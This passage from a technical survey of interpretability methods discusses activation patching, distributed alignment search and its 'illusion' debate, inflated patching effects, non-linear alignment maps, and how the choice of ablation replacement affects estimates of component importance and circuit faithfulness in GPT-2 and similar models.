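Patching the mixed direction changes the output to 5, as patching h₃ does, although copying h₁ and h₂ in full has no effect. The patch works only because it copies part of what those two units contain and leaves the rest unchanged.

A patch's distance from natural states doesn't reveal whether it credits a mechanism the model does not use. All natural states lie on the line (x, 0, x). The mixed patch is 2.45 from that line, but the patch of h₃, the unit that carries the signal, is 2.83 away. In this example, a researcher who trusted the patch closer to natural states would choose the wrong patch.

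### A direction for name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. In this task, the model is given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the repeated name's position, first or second, to the residual stream. Heads in later layers, called "name movers", use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

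The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden units of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch makes the model give the wrong name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not appear in the DAS training data.

The table shows the average fall in the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name now tends to score higher. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

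| What the patch copies | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

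Copying the whole MLP state made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but copying only one direction of that state cut the logit difference by almost half. For an average sentence, with a logit difference of about 3.5, that lowers the odds in favour of the right name from 33:1 to about 6.5:1.

The disconnected part is easy to identify in an MLP. The MLP's 3,072 hidden units affect the rest of the network only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so the matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, in which changes have no effect. The learned direction had a component of length about 0.65 inside the null space and one of about 0.75 outside it, close to the equal mix that the theory predicts. Removing the null-space component, which has no effect by itself, cut the effect of patching from 46.7% to 13.5%.

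Patching along the residual direction, by contrast, kept most of its effect when the researchers removed the disconnected part. Every part of the residual stream is read by at least one later layer, so they defined the disconnected part as the part that the three main name movers don't read. The learned direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient direction that most shifts these heads' attention between the two names, and the earlier heads that Wang and colleagues had identified write to it.

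Makelov and colleagues attribute the difference to the residual stream being a bottleneck. Whatever earlier layers compute at the last position has to pass through it to reach later layers at that position. In the MLP, the signal can go around the patched component.

### From patched facts to edited facts

The second experiment concerned facts in GPT-2 XL. For a pair of prompts like the earlier ones about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, DAS learned one MLP direction. Patching along this direction often made the model give the other landmark's city. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated the effect, and copying the whole MLP state had a negligible effect on the scores.

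Patches of this kind are closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the output matrix W of one MLP layer. ROME replaces W by W + abᵀ for two vectors a and b (a "rank-one" edit), which adds (b·x)a to the layer's output for a hidden state x. Patching x along v from a state x′ adds

(v·x′ − v·x)Wv

If x′ is zero and v may have any length, the patch changes W's output by −(v·x)Wv, as a rank-one edit to W would. Makelov and colleagues computed the v that best imitated each ROME edit. In layers 20 to 35, the imitation was very similar to the original edit by all their measures. But without the null-space part of v, the imitation raised the probability of the new fact by less than a thousandth of the possible increase.

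This gives a mechanistic explanation for why ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues had reported. Using a dormant pathway isn't a fault in ROME, because an editor is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

### Tests for a learned direction

The experiments suggest several checks for a direction that DAS or a similar method has found:

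- Patch the whole component. In GPT-2 small, the contrast between −8% and 46.7% was the first sign of trouble.
- Remove the part of the direction that later weights can't read, and patch again. A direction that carries the concept should keep most of its effect.
- Project natural states onto both parts. If only the disconnected part separates the two kinds of input, the other part is dormant.
- Compare what the component writes before and after the patch. The layer-8 MLP normally wrote little about name order in the direction that the name movers read, but after the patch it wrote a strong signal.
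- Repeat the search with random weights in the component. In GPT-2 small, DAS then found a direction with an even larger effect, so the effect depended on where the MLP sits more than on what it had learned.

Makelov and colleagues also use the random-weight result to argue that the problem is common. Suppose that two components communicate through the residual stream and an unused MLP lies between them. The MLP's hidden units compute their values from the residual stream, so they will usually contain a trace of the signal. Its output matrix can usually write in the direction that the receiving component reads. These are the two requirements for the mixed direction, and the MLP can meet both without taking part in the task. The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence comes from two tasks in two GPT-2 models.

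A larger subspace doesn't solve the problem. The MLP patch reduced the logit difference by 62% with 100 dimensions, somewhat more than with one. The researchers recommend running DAS in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

### Why Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion"

In their 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, who include several inventors of DAS, call these effects discoveries about distributed representations. Their main objection is that a direction should not be rejected for having a large component in the null space, which later weights ignore. A good representation of a concept can have such a component, because inputs make hidden states vary in many directions and nothing forces this variation to avoid the null space.

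They support this with the three-unit network. The direction h₃ is the obviously correct one, but part of it lies in the null space of the output weights (0, 2, 1). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8, while patching along the full h₃ changes it to 5. By this test, the correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect and looks like an illusion.

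The example depends on leaving the shortened vector at its length of 0.45. Patching a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling, the same patch gives 5 again. Rescaling therefore closes the gap, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would widen it. The removal test still can't identify the illusion in this network, the example that introduced it, because the network has a single output. The readable part of any direction is a multiple of (0, 2, 1), so after rescaling the mixed direction keeps 100%, as h₃ does. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40%, twice as much as h₃.

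The test works better in a real MLP, where hundreds of dimensions are readable. Suppose v is exactly the direction in which two natural states differ. Patching along its readable part, after rescaling, copies the entire readable part of that difference, so it has the same effect on the MLP's output as copying the whole state, however large the null-space part is. If v instead mixes a disconnected direction with one that is dormant and fully readable, patching has no effect once the disconnected part is removed. So a correct direction doesn't fail the test just because natural states also vary in the null space.

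Wu and colleagues also doubt that the learned MLP direction has much effect. Patching it flipped the prediction in only 4.2% of cases, while the model solves the task about 91.6% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. They add that a percentage fall in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same. However, the probabilities of the two names are rarely this close on this task. Makelov and colleagues argue that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a 46.7% fall in the logit difference from patching one of them is substantial even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

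The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, and the researchers tested each direction on the pair it was learned from. Such a direction may not work for any other fact, and it supports only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the source prompt's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, which used held-out sentences, or to the analysis of ROME, which doesn't rely on DAS.

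The two groups largely agree on the facts of the name-order task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, interchange accuracy was about 70% for the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% for the MLP's hidden units. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. The attention output of the same layer reached 48%, but each head alone reached 0%, so the heads seem to supply the signal jointly.

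Researchers still disagree about how to describe a component that has no effect as a whole but contains a direction that does. One could say that the component takes no part in the task, or that it contains two directions that each carry the signal and cancel out. Wu and colleagues compare the three-unit network to the calculation x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways, and regard both descriptions as legitimate abstractions.

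The network's algebra supports them here. If we rotate the coordinates so that the mixed direction becomes an axis, that axis receives the input and passes it on, just as h₃ did. The other two axes are a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Patching h₃ now moves the state along the new dormant axis, while the mixed patch leaves that axis at 0. Which patch activates a dormant direction therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

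Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this for their small network. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden units with the residual stream, and that there is good evidence these components do different jobs. They also consider it unlikely that strong signals cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another. These are plausibility arguments, and they assume that the architecture's components are the right units of explanation. Still, the random-weight experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP had learned two useful copies of the signal.

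### When the rest of the state pushes back

Tanyel and Ayvaz start from a more general puzzle. Methods such as DAS often find a part of a state that, when patched, changes the output more than patching the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training and transfers everything the network computed at that place.

Let Δ be the difference between the two hidden states, and let w be the gradient of the output measure, here the log odds of one answer over another. For small changes, moving the state by δ changes the output by about w·δ. Copying the whole state therefore has the effect w·Δ, and copying along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

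e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the space into perpendicular directions, the edits along each direction add up to Δ, so to first order their effects add up to w·Δ. One part has more effect than the whole exactly when the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

In two dimensions, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the inputs differ. But patching along the direction that bisects the angle between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207. This patch changes the state by about (0.854, 0.354), so it moves the second coordinate by 0.354 even though that coordinate is the same for both inputs. The remaining part of Δ, perpendicular to the patched direction, is (0.146, −0.354). Its effect is −0.207, mostly because it undoes that movement.

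If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, because the output does not depend on the only coordinate in which the inputs differ. Patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of ½. This is Makelov and colleagues' illusion again, with Δ as the disconnected direction and w as the dormant one.

For a single pair of inputs with an angle θ below 90° between w and Δ, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole state, is

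½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1 at 0°, 1.5 at 60° and 6.2 at 85°. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last hidden state before the output, which gives 3.3.

This cannot be detected from the size of the edit, because such a patch never moves the state further than copying the whole state would. At 79.7°, the strongest patch is 77% as long as the natural difference between the two states but has 3.3 times the effect. The patched state always lies on the sphere whose diameter joins the two natural states, so its distance from the nearer one is at most 71% of the distance between them.

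An illusion can also occur without an excess. In the three-unit network, patching the mixed direction raises the output by 4, patching the perpendicular direction in the h₁–h₂ plane lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4. Patching the whole state also raises it by 4, so the mixed direction shows no excess. In GPT-2, the residual direction that passed the tests did show an excess, reducing the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one.

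### The objective decides how far a patch goes

Whether a method exploits the excess depends on its training objective. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, keeps falling as the patched model becomes more certain of the source input's answer, even once it is more certain than the unpatched model is on the source input itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with objectives that have a fixed target.

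They trained DAS on up to 90 tasks in each of fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last hidden state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect, T, as replacing the whole input, so any effect larger than T is an excess. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to the squared difference between the effect and T, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%.

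Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the excess, because DAS also exceeded T on held-out templates for the name task, in all 13 cases with two names. A second property that changes along with the intended one doesn't explain it either. Some tasks about singular and plural subjects changed the noun as well as the number, but the excess was about as large on new pairs that changed only the number.

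The most relevant alternative is CDAS, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026. They argue that maximising a probability makes steering prone to overfitting. CDAS makes the same swaps as DAS, but it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the patched model's next-token probabilities and those of the source run. This objective does not reward making the patched model more certain than the source run.

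At the last hidden state, CDAS had a median effect of 0.91 to 1.06 times T across the models in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests. CDAS therefore removes the general tendency to overshoot, but it doesn't reliably match the whole state in each task, since results for single cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95.

This remedy works less well earlier in the network, where a single state usually carries only part of the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 18,221 places in six smaller models. DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, typically by 0.14 T. At 4,300 places, the direction DAS learned had a significant positive effect but copying the whole state did not. These effects were mostly small (median 0.04 T). CDAS produced such effects at 3,720 places. Its objective is to match the output of the full source run, even at places through which almost nothing passes.

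Using squared error with T as the target had the same weakness and left a median excess of 0.09 T, compared with 0.11 T for cross-entropy. The excess largely disappeared only when the target was the effect of copying the whole state at the same place.

This is good evidence that the objective controls the size of the effect, but weaker evidence that a better target leads to a better direction. In the three-unit network, patching either h₃ or the mixed direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so an objective based on that effect would score them equally.

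Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. A learned patch can make later heads attend more strongly to the patched position, even when copying the whole state would not. Fixing all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run removed 58% of the summed excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

The theory is an approximation that assumes small changes, and at 4,894 places at least one learned direction exceeded the predicted maximum. The measured comparisons with whole-state patching don't depend on that approximation.

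### Checking published effects

The CausalGym benchmark ranks methods by how strongly their patches shift the output. In its published results, the median score of DAS was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the two inputs, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. This error doesn't explain DAS's lead. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS outscored whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600 cases. With the code corrected, DAS stayed ahead on the other 19 tasks at all five sizes tested.

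The researchers then measured the excess where DAS scored best, and it accounted for the whole gap. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which subtracts the score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models. A high CausalGym score is therefore poor evidence that DAS locates concepts better than other methods.

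In another study, Tigges and colleagues reported that patching a sentiment direction in Pythia 1.4B scored 109.8%, at a location where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. A re-run gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not score higher than the whole state.

Benchmarks that count correct answers can fail to show when patching part of a state has a larger effect than copying the whole state. If copying the whole state already gives the right answer for every pair, a stronger patch can't improve the accuracy. Both methods scored 100% at 322 of the places where DAS had a significantly larger effect.

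Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives more.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, and don't count any excess as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference shows no effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

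In each case, they also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The whole check needs at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and no gradients. The table shows their results, as multiples of T, for Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it".

| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
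| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "cherished", patching the learned direction has more than eight times the effect of patching the whole state, and almost all of that effect depends on changed attention. At the last state, freezing attention makes no difference because no attention heads follow, so the excess comes only from the geometry of Δ and w. The last state is a bottleneck in the residual stream, so patching at bottlenecks, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, doesn't prevent inflated effects.

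The check fails when a state contains two genuine signals that oppose each other. Suppose one raises the log odds by 3 and the other lowers them by 2. Patching the whole state then has an effect of 1, while patching only the first signal has an effect of 3. The second patch describes the first signal correctly, but whole-state patching measures only the net effect, so it can't distinguish this case from a patch that moves the state somewhere no input would. The reference can also be too low if the network spreads a signal over three or more parts of the sentence.

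Tanyel and Ayvaz don't claim to settle the dispute about illusions. Someone who agrees with Wu and colleagues can still regard an excess as latent causal structure. With the check, both sides can at least see how much of the effect is in question.

### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the hidden state before swapping coordinates. This may be too restrictive, since a network may encode a variable along a curve, such as the circle for days of the week. But replacing the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function, called an alignment map, creates a worse problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network then appears to implement any algorithm for its task.

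The theorem has five assumptions. The set of possible inputs is countable, different inputs always give different hidden states, and every output is reachable from some state at each layer. The network must also have enough units to match the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task.

Unnatural states roughly explain why the result holds. Suppose the map turns the states for two inputs into the pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), where the first entry is supposed to be a variable in the algorithm. Swapping the first entry produces (a₂, b₁), which need not correspond to any input. If the map is unrestricted, its inverse can send this pair to a hidden state that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the swap can succeed because of the map even if the model does not use the algorithm.

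The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting and note that the proof does not guarantee that one could learn it from limited data. Their experiments show that learning can be easy in practice. They trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and tested them on held-out examples of the name task. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size, although the two smallest models never learn the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model starts to learn the task only around step 3,000.

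Flexible maps also removed evidence that linear maps had provided about where a network stores its intermediate results. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs and checks whether the results agree, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in the first, while non-linear maps were close to perfect in every layer. For one of the three algorithms tested, however, accuracy stayed near 50% with all maps, probably because even the most powerful map was too small.

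Linear maps were much more informative about training. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their accuracy rose with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal tests of this kind need an assumption about how networks encode information, and that there is not yet a principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who train classifiers on hidden states have faced the same problem for years without resolving it.

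Restricting the map to rotations avoids the worst cases, but patching a single linear direction can still inflate effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest also requiring that a location count as carrying a variable only if the network itself produces the effect there. They leave open how to build this requirement into the theory and which published results would meet it.

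## What should replace an ablated component?

Ablation is meant to remove the information in a component's output, but some value must replace that output, and even a vector of zeros affects later layers.

If the loss rises after an ablation, researchers usually conclude that the network needs the component. Li and Janson point out that the rise has two sources. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the input, and spoofing, introduced earlier, is the harm that the replacement value does by itself. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. They therefore ask how well the model could have done at best without the component, and measure importance by the ablation loss gap

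Δ = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the full model's output on a random input X from the task, and M(X, a) is its output when the value a replaces the component's own value. L is a loss that compares the two outputs. If two methods remove the same information about the input and one has a larger gap, spoofing accounts for the difference.

### The replacement values

In the table, c(x) is the component's output on input x, x′ is another input from the same dataset, and π(x) is a matched prompt that differs from x only in the details that matter for the task.

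| Method | Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | How it can produce an unnatural state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component writes | Nothing | The component may never write anything near zero |
| Gaussian noise | e + ε for a token embedding e, with ε drawn from N(0, 9Σ) | Part of the information about the token | The rest of e | No token has such an embedding |
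| Mean | E[c(X′)] | Whatever varies across the dataset | Whatever is constant across it | The average may be far from every real output |
| Resample | c(x′) for a random x′ | Whatever is specific to x | Whatever is constant, plus information about x′ | The value may contradict the other components |
| Counterfactual | c(π(x)) | Whatever differs between x and π(x) | Everything the two prompts share | The same contradiction, usually milder |
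| Counterfactual mean | E[c(π(X′))] | Whatever varies across the matched prompts | Whatever is constant across them | The average may be far from every real output |
| Optimal | The constant a* with the smallest Δ | Whatever varies across the task | The constant that helps most | Nothing keeps a* close to real outputs |

These methods can disagree widely about one component. Suppose that a variable s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, that one component writes c = 5 + s and another writes r = s, and that the network outputs

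y = r + 3|c − 5 − r|

In a natural run c − 5 always equals r, so the last term, a dormant pathway, is zero and the output is s. Zero ablation of the first component activates this pathway strongly and causes an error of 18 or 12, for a mean squared error of 234. Mean ablation sets c to 5 and always causes an error of 3, for a mean squared error of 9. With resampling, c has the right value half the time and the error is otherwise 6, for a mean squared error of 18. The optimal constant is 5, the same as the mean.

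The estimates therefore range from 9 to 234. Yet the second component carries the same information as the first, and the network could work without the first if its later weights were different. Even the best constant can't remove all the spoofing here.

### Why zero is arbitrary, and when a mean fails

Zero ablation is the most literal form of removal, because the residual stream is a sum and setting a component's output to zero is the same as deleting the component. Mean ablation is the same as replacing the component with a fixed bias. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses ablation to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts that one task needs. By the paper's formula, an attention head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 parameters, which mean ablation replaces with 768.

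Pruning creates a new model for which the resulting states are natural, so it doesn't matter whether the original model ever produced them. But someone who wants to explain the original model needs a replacement that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices in how its weights are written down, and zero does depend on them.

In a model with bias terms, we can add a constant vector k to everything one attention head writes and subtract k from the bias of the same attention layer without changing the layer's total output on any input. But zero-ablating the head now also removes k and leaves −k in the bias, so it can have a completely different effect. Mean, resample and optimal ablation give the same result in both versions of the model, because their replacement values also shift by k.

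A mean activation depends on the dataset used to compute it. If every prompt in the dataset calls for a name as the next word, the mean output may still cause later layers to predict a name, and remove only the information about which name it should be. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between names, but it hides the components that determine that a name should come next.

A mean can also be an unnatural value, like the empty centre of the weekday circle. Suppose a component writes only +1 or −1, equally often, and a later unit is active only for inputs between −½ and ½. The unit is silent in every natural run. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with 0, which activates the unit, so the component may look important for a reason unrelated to normal processing. Resampling never activates the unit, because it replaces the output with either +1 or −1.

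This failure occurs only if later layers respond nonlinearly. If everything after the component were linear and the loss were squared error, the mean would be the best constant replacement, and resampling would give exactly twice the loss of mean ablation. Real networks are far from linear, but a linear approximation may be reasonable for small components, which would help explain why mean ablation often works tolerably well.

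### Noise against a real alternative prompt

Researchers usually use Gaussian noise to corrupt the input to a patching experiment. They add it to the embeddings of the key tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore one component at a time to its original value and measure how far this moves the model back toward the right answer.

The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings in each coordinate, so a noised embedding is typically √10, or about 3.2, times as far from the average embedding as an ordinary one. The noise also moves the embedding about twice the typical distance between the embeddings of two unrelated tokens.

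*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared corrupting the key tokens with noise to swapping them for similar ones, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, tested on 145 pairs of prompts, noise gave a clear peak in the patching effect around MLP layer 16. An influential earlier study had used this peak to argue that such layers store facts. The peak was much weaker with swapped tokens. The maximum effect was two to five times as large with noise, depending on how many adjacent layers the researchers restored together.

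In indirect object identification, the task of choosing between Mary and John, noise disrupts how the name-mover heads work as well as removing the information about which name is repeated. On ordinary prompts, these heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names reverses their roles but keeps this pattern. With noise, the heads put 26% of their attention on the correct name and 21% on the other.

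Restoring the earlier heads that signal the repeated name recovered the whole logit difference after a token swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one first-layer head that normally helps with the task appear harmful. The researchers call this evidence tentative and don't claim that all results from noise are illusory. Token swaps also localised more sharply on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, and the researchers still recommend them whenever a suitable alternative prompt exists.

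### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Resampling seems to avoid the problems of replacing a component's output with zero, noise or the mean, because the replacement value always comes from a real run. If x′ comes from the same dataset as x, the resampled output has exactly the same distribution as the original, so the two can't be distinguished by measuring that component alone.

As with whole-state patching, though, the resampled value can conflict with the rest of the run. In the example with the variable s, the two components write either 6 and 1 or 4 and −1. Resampling the first one produces 4 with 1, or 6 with −1, in half of all runs. These combinations activate the dormant pathway and never occur naturally, although all four numbers are common individually. Resampling creates such conflicts more often when the component's output overlaps more with information elsewhere in the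 network.

Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement activation from a matched prompt, which reduces conflicts with the rest of the run. For the name task, this prompt keeps the sentence but replaces the names with random others, so the two runs agree about grammar, length, place and object. Li and Janson think this may be the best of the older methods where it is available, but they object that someone has to invent a suitable match for every new task, which may be impossible for general behaviour. They also object that the replacement still depends on the input, so it may carry information that helps the model.

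*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* notes that researchers who explain predictions by deleting input features faced the same trade-off earlier. Blanking out part of an image produces an input unlike any training image, so accuracy may fall as much because the input is strange as because pixels are missing. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on the altered images before measuring accuracy, which makes those images familiar but tests a different model. Another approach uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features by averaging the effect of adding each one to different subsets of the others. The on-manifold version fills in missing features with values that are likely given the features that remain. This keeps the inputs realistic, but a feature that the model ignores can then receive credit because it is correlated with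 one that the model uses. Drawing a component's replacement value from runs that agree with the rest of the hidden state would have the same advantage and drawback.

### The best constant

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, searches for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a smaller loss gap than the best constant. A random replacement's gap is the average of the gaps for the constants it might take, and an average can't be below the smallest value in it. This result covers zero, mean and resample ablation, which are all independent of the input, but not counterfactual ablation or noise. In practice the researchers start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which finds a good constant but not necessarily the best one.

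The table compares the methods on every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, using the name task. For each method, it gives the optimal gap as a share of that method's gap for the median component, and the rank correlation between the method's scores and those from counterfactual ablation.

| Method | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
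|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation therefore overstates the damage about ninefold, resampling almost sixfold and mean ablation threefold. By Li and Janson's argument, all of the excess is spoofing. The resampling gap is a little under twice the mean gap, which is close to the linear approximation. For most uses, the correlations matter more because they measure how well each method ranks components, and mean ablation and resampling do almost equally well on them.

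The second application was circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of connections between components that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task while everything else is ablated. On the name task, circuits of 1,000 connections had a loss gap 32% lower with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

Under the other methods, automated searches found smaller circuits with a gap 84% to 85% lower than that of the circuit earlier researchers had worked out by hand, which would suggest that the manual circuit was poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. On a second task, completing a year with a later one, the improvements were 70% to 84% under the other methods and 42% under optimal ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing had made the manual circuits look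 worse than they were. This is plausible, but they assume that the manual circuits are close to correct.

They also repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, replacing the noised subject with an optimal constant. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it to 8.7%, so the noise had left more information about the subject. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while with noise, restoring any five attention layers at that token recovered at most 20.2%. Part of this difference comes from the method, because they trained a separate constant for each set of layers to maximize the recovery from restoring that set. The results for layers that seem unimportant are more convincing, because the constant gave lower recovery there despite this training.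 Around layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

A third use is to read a prediction from a middle layer. Li and Janson replaced the output of every later attention layer at the last token with a trained constant and let the later MLPs run as usual. In GPT-2 XL, the loss of these predictions was within 0.01 of the full model's from about layer 35 onward. The tuned lens, a trained linear map for the same purpose, didn't get that close even at the last layer.

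Optimal ablation doesn't ensure that activations stay on the manifold, because it chooses a* only to minimize the loss. a* may be a vector that the component never outputs, and it may lower the loss by activating a dormant pathway that happens to help. There is little room for this with one component, but the constants for hundreds of ablated components amount to a substantial set of trained biases. A circuit may then do well partly because these constants supply what the removed parts normally contribute on every prompt. Comparing each a* with the component's natural outputs would show the extent of the problem. The low loss gaps are good evidence that older methods exaggerate importance, but weaker evidence that the ablated model computes its answer in the usual way.

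### How circuit scores depend on the ablation

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed the choices this involves and found that seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. They then varied the choices for the manual circuit for the name task. In the original test, this circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names.

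Using resampled values instead of the mean lowered the score. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised it substantially, and the median score was well over 100% when the researchers ablated connections only at the token positions that the circuit leaves out. Ablating at every position lowered the score. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. The original study used about seven prompts per sentence template, so part of its score may reflect a noisy average.

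The score even depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's gave a lower score than calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging. The second method is fragile because the denominator is close to zero when the model gives the two names nearly equal logits, and some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

Miller and colleagues argue that none of these scores is simply the right one, using a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program instead of trained. The program reports what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the model carries only the position of each token. Position is the same for every input of a given length, so resampling the connection changes nothing, which implies that it isn't part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position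 and breaks the program, which implies that the connection is part of the circuit after all. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same type of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it.

The choice of ablation therefore affects what an experiment measures. Zero ablation tests what the model needs to do the whole task, including the parts that are the same for every prompt, while mean and resample ablation test what it needs to tell one prompt from another. For the name task, zero ablation also tests how the model knows that a name comes next. This explains some of the differences between methods, but not why mean and resample ablation disagree, since both keep what is constant and remove what varies. Spoofing is the more likely reason for that disagreement.

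A newer comparison, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), is more reassuring. They studied circuits for six tasks in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, running their main tests with zero ablation and repeating them with mean ablation. Necessity is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its circuit rather than a random set of units of the same size and make-up, as a share of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit rather than another task's. EAP-IG and RelP are two gradient-based methods of choosing which units belong to a circuit.

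| Circuit units and selection method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

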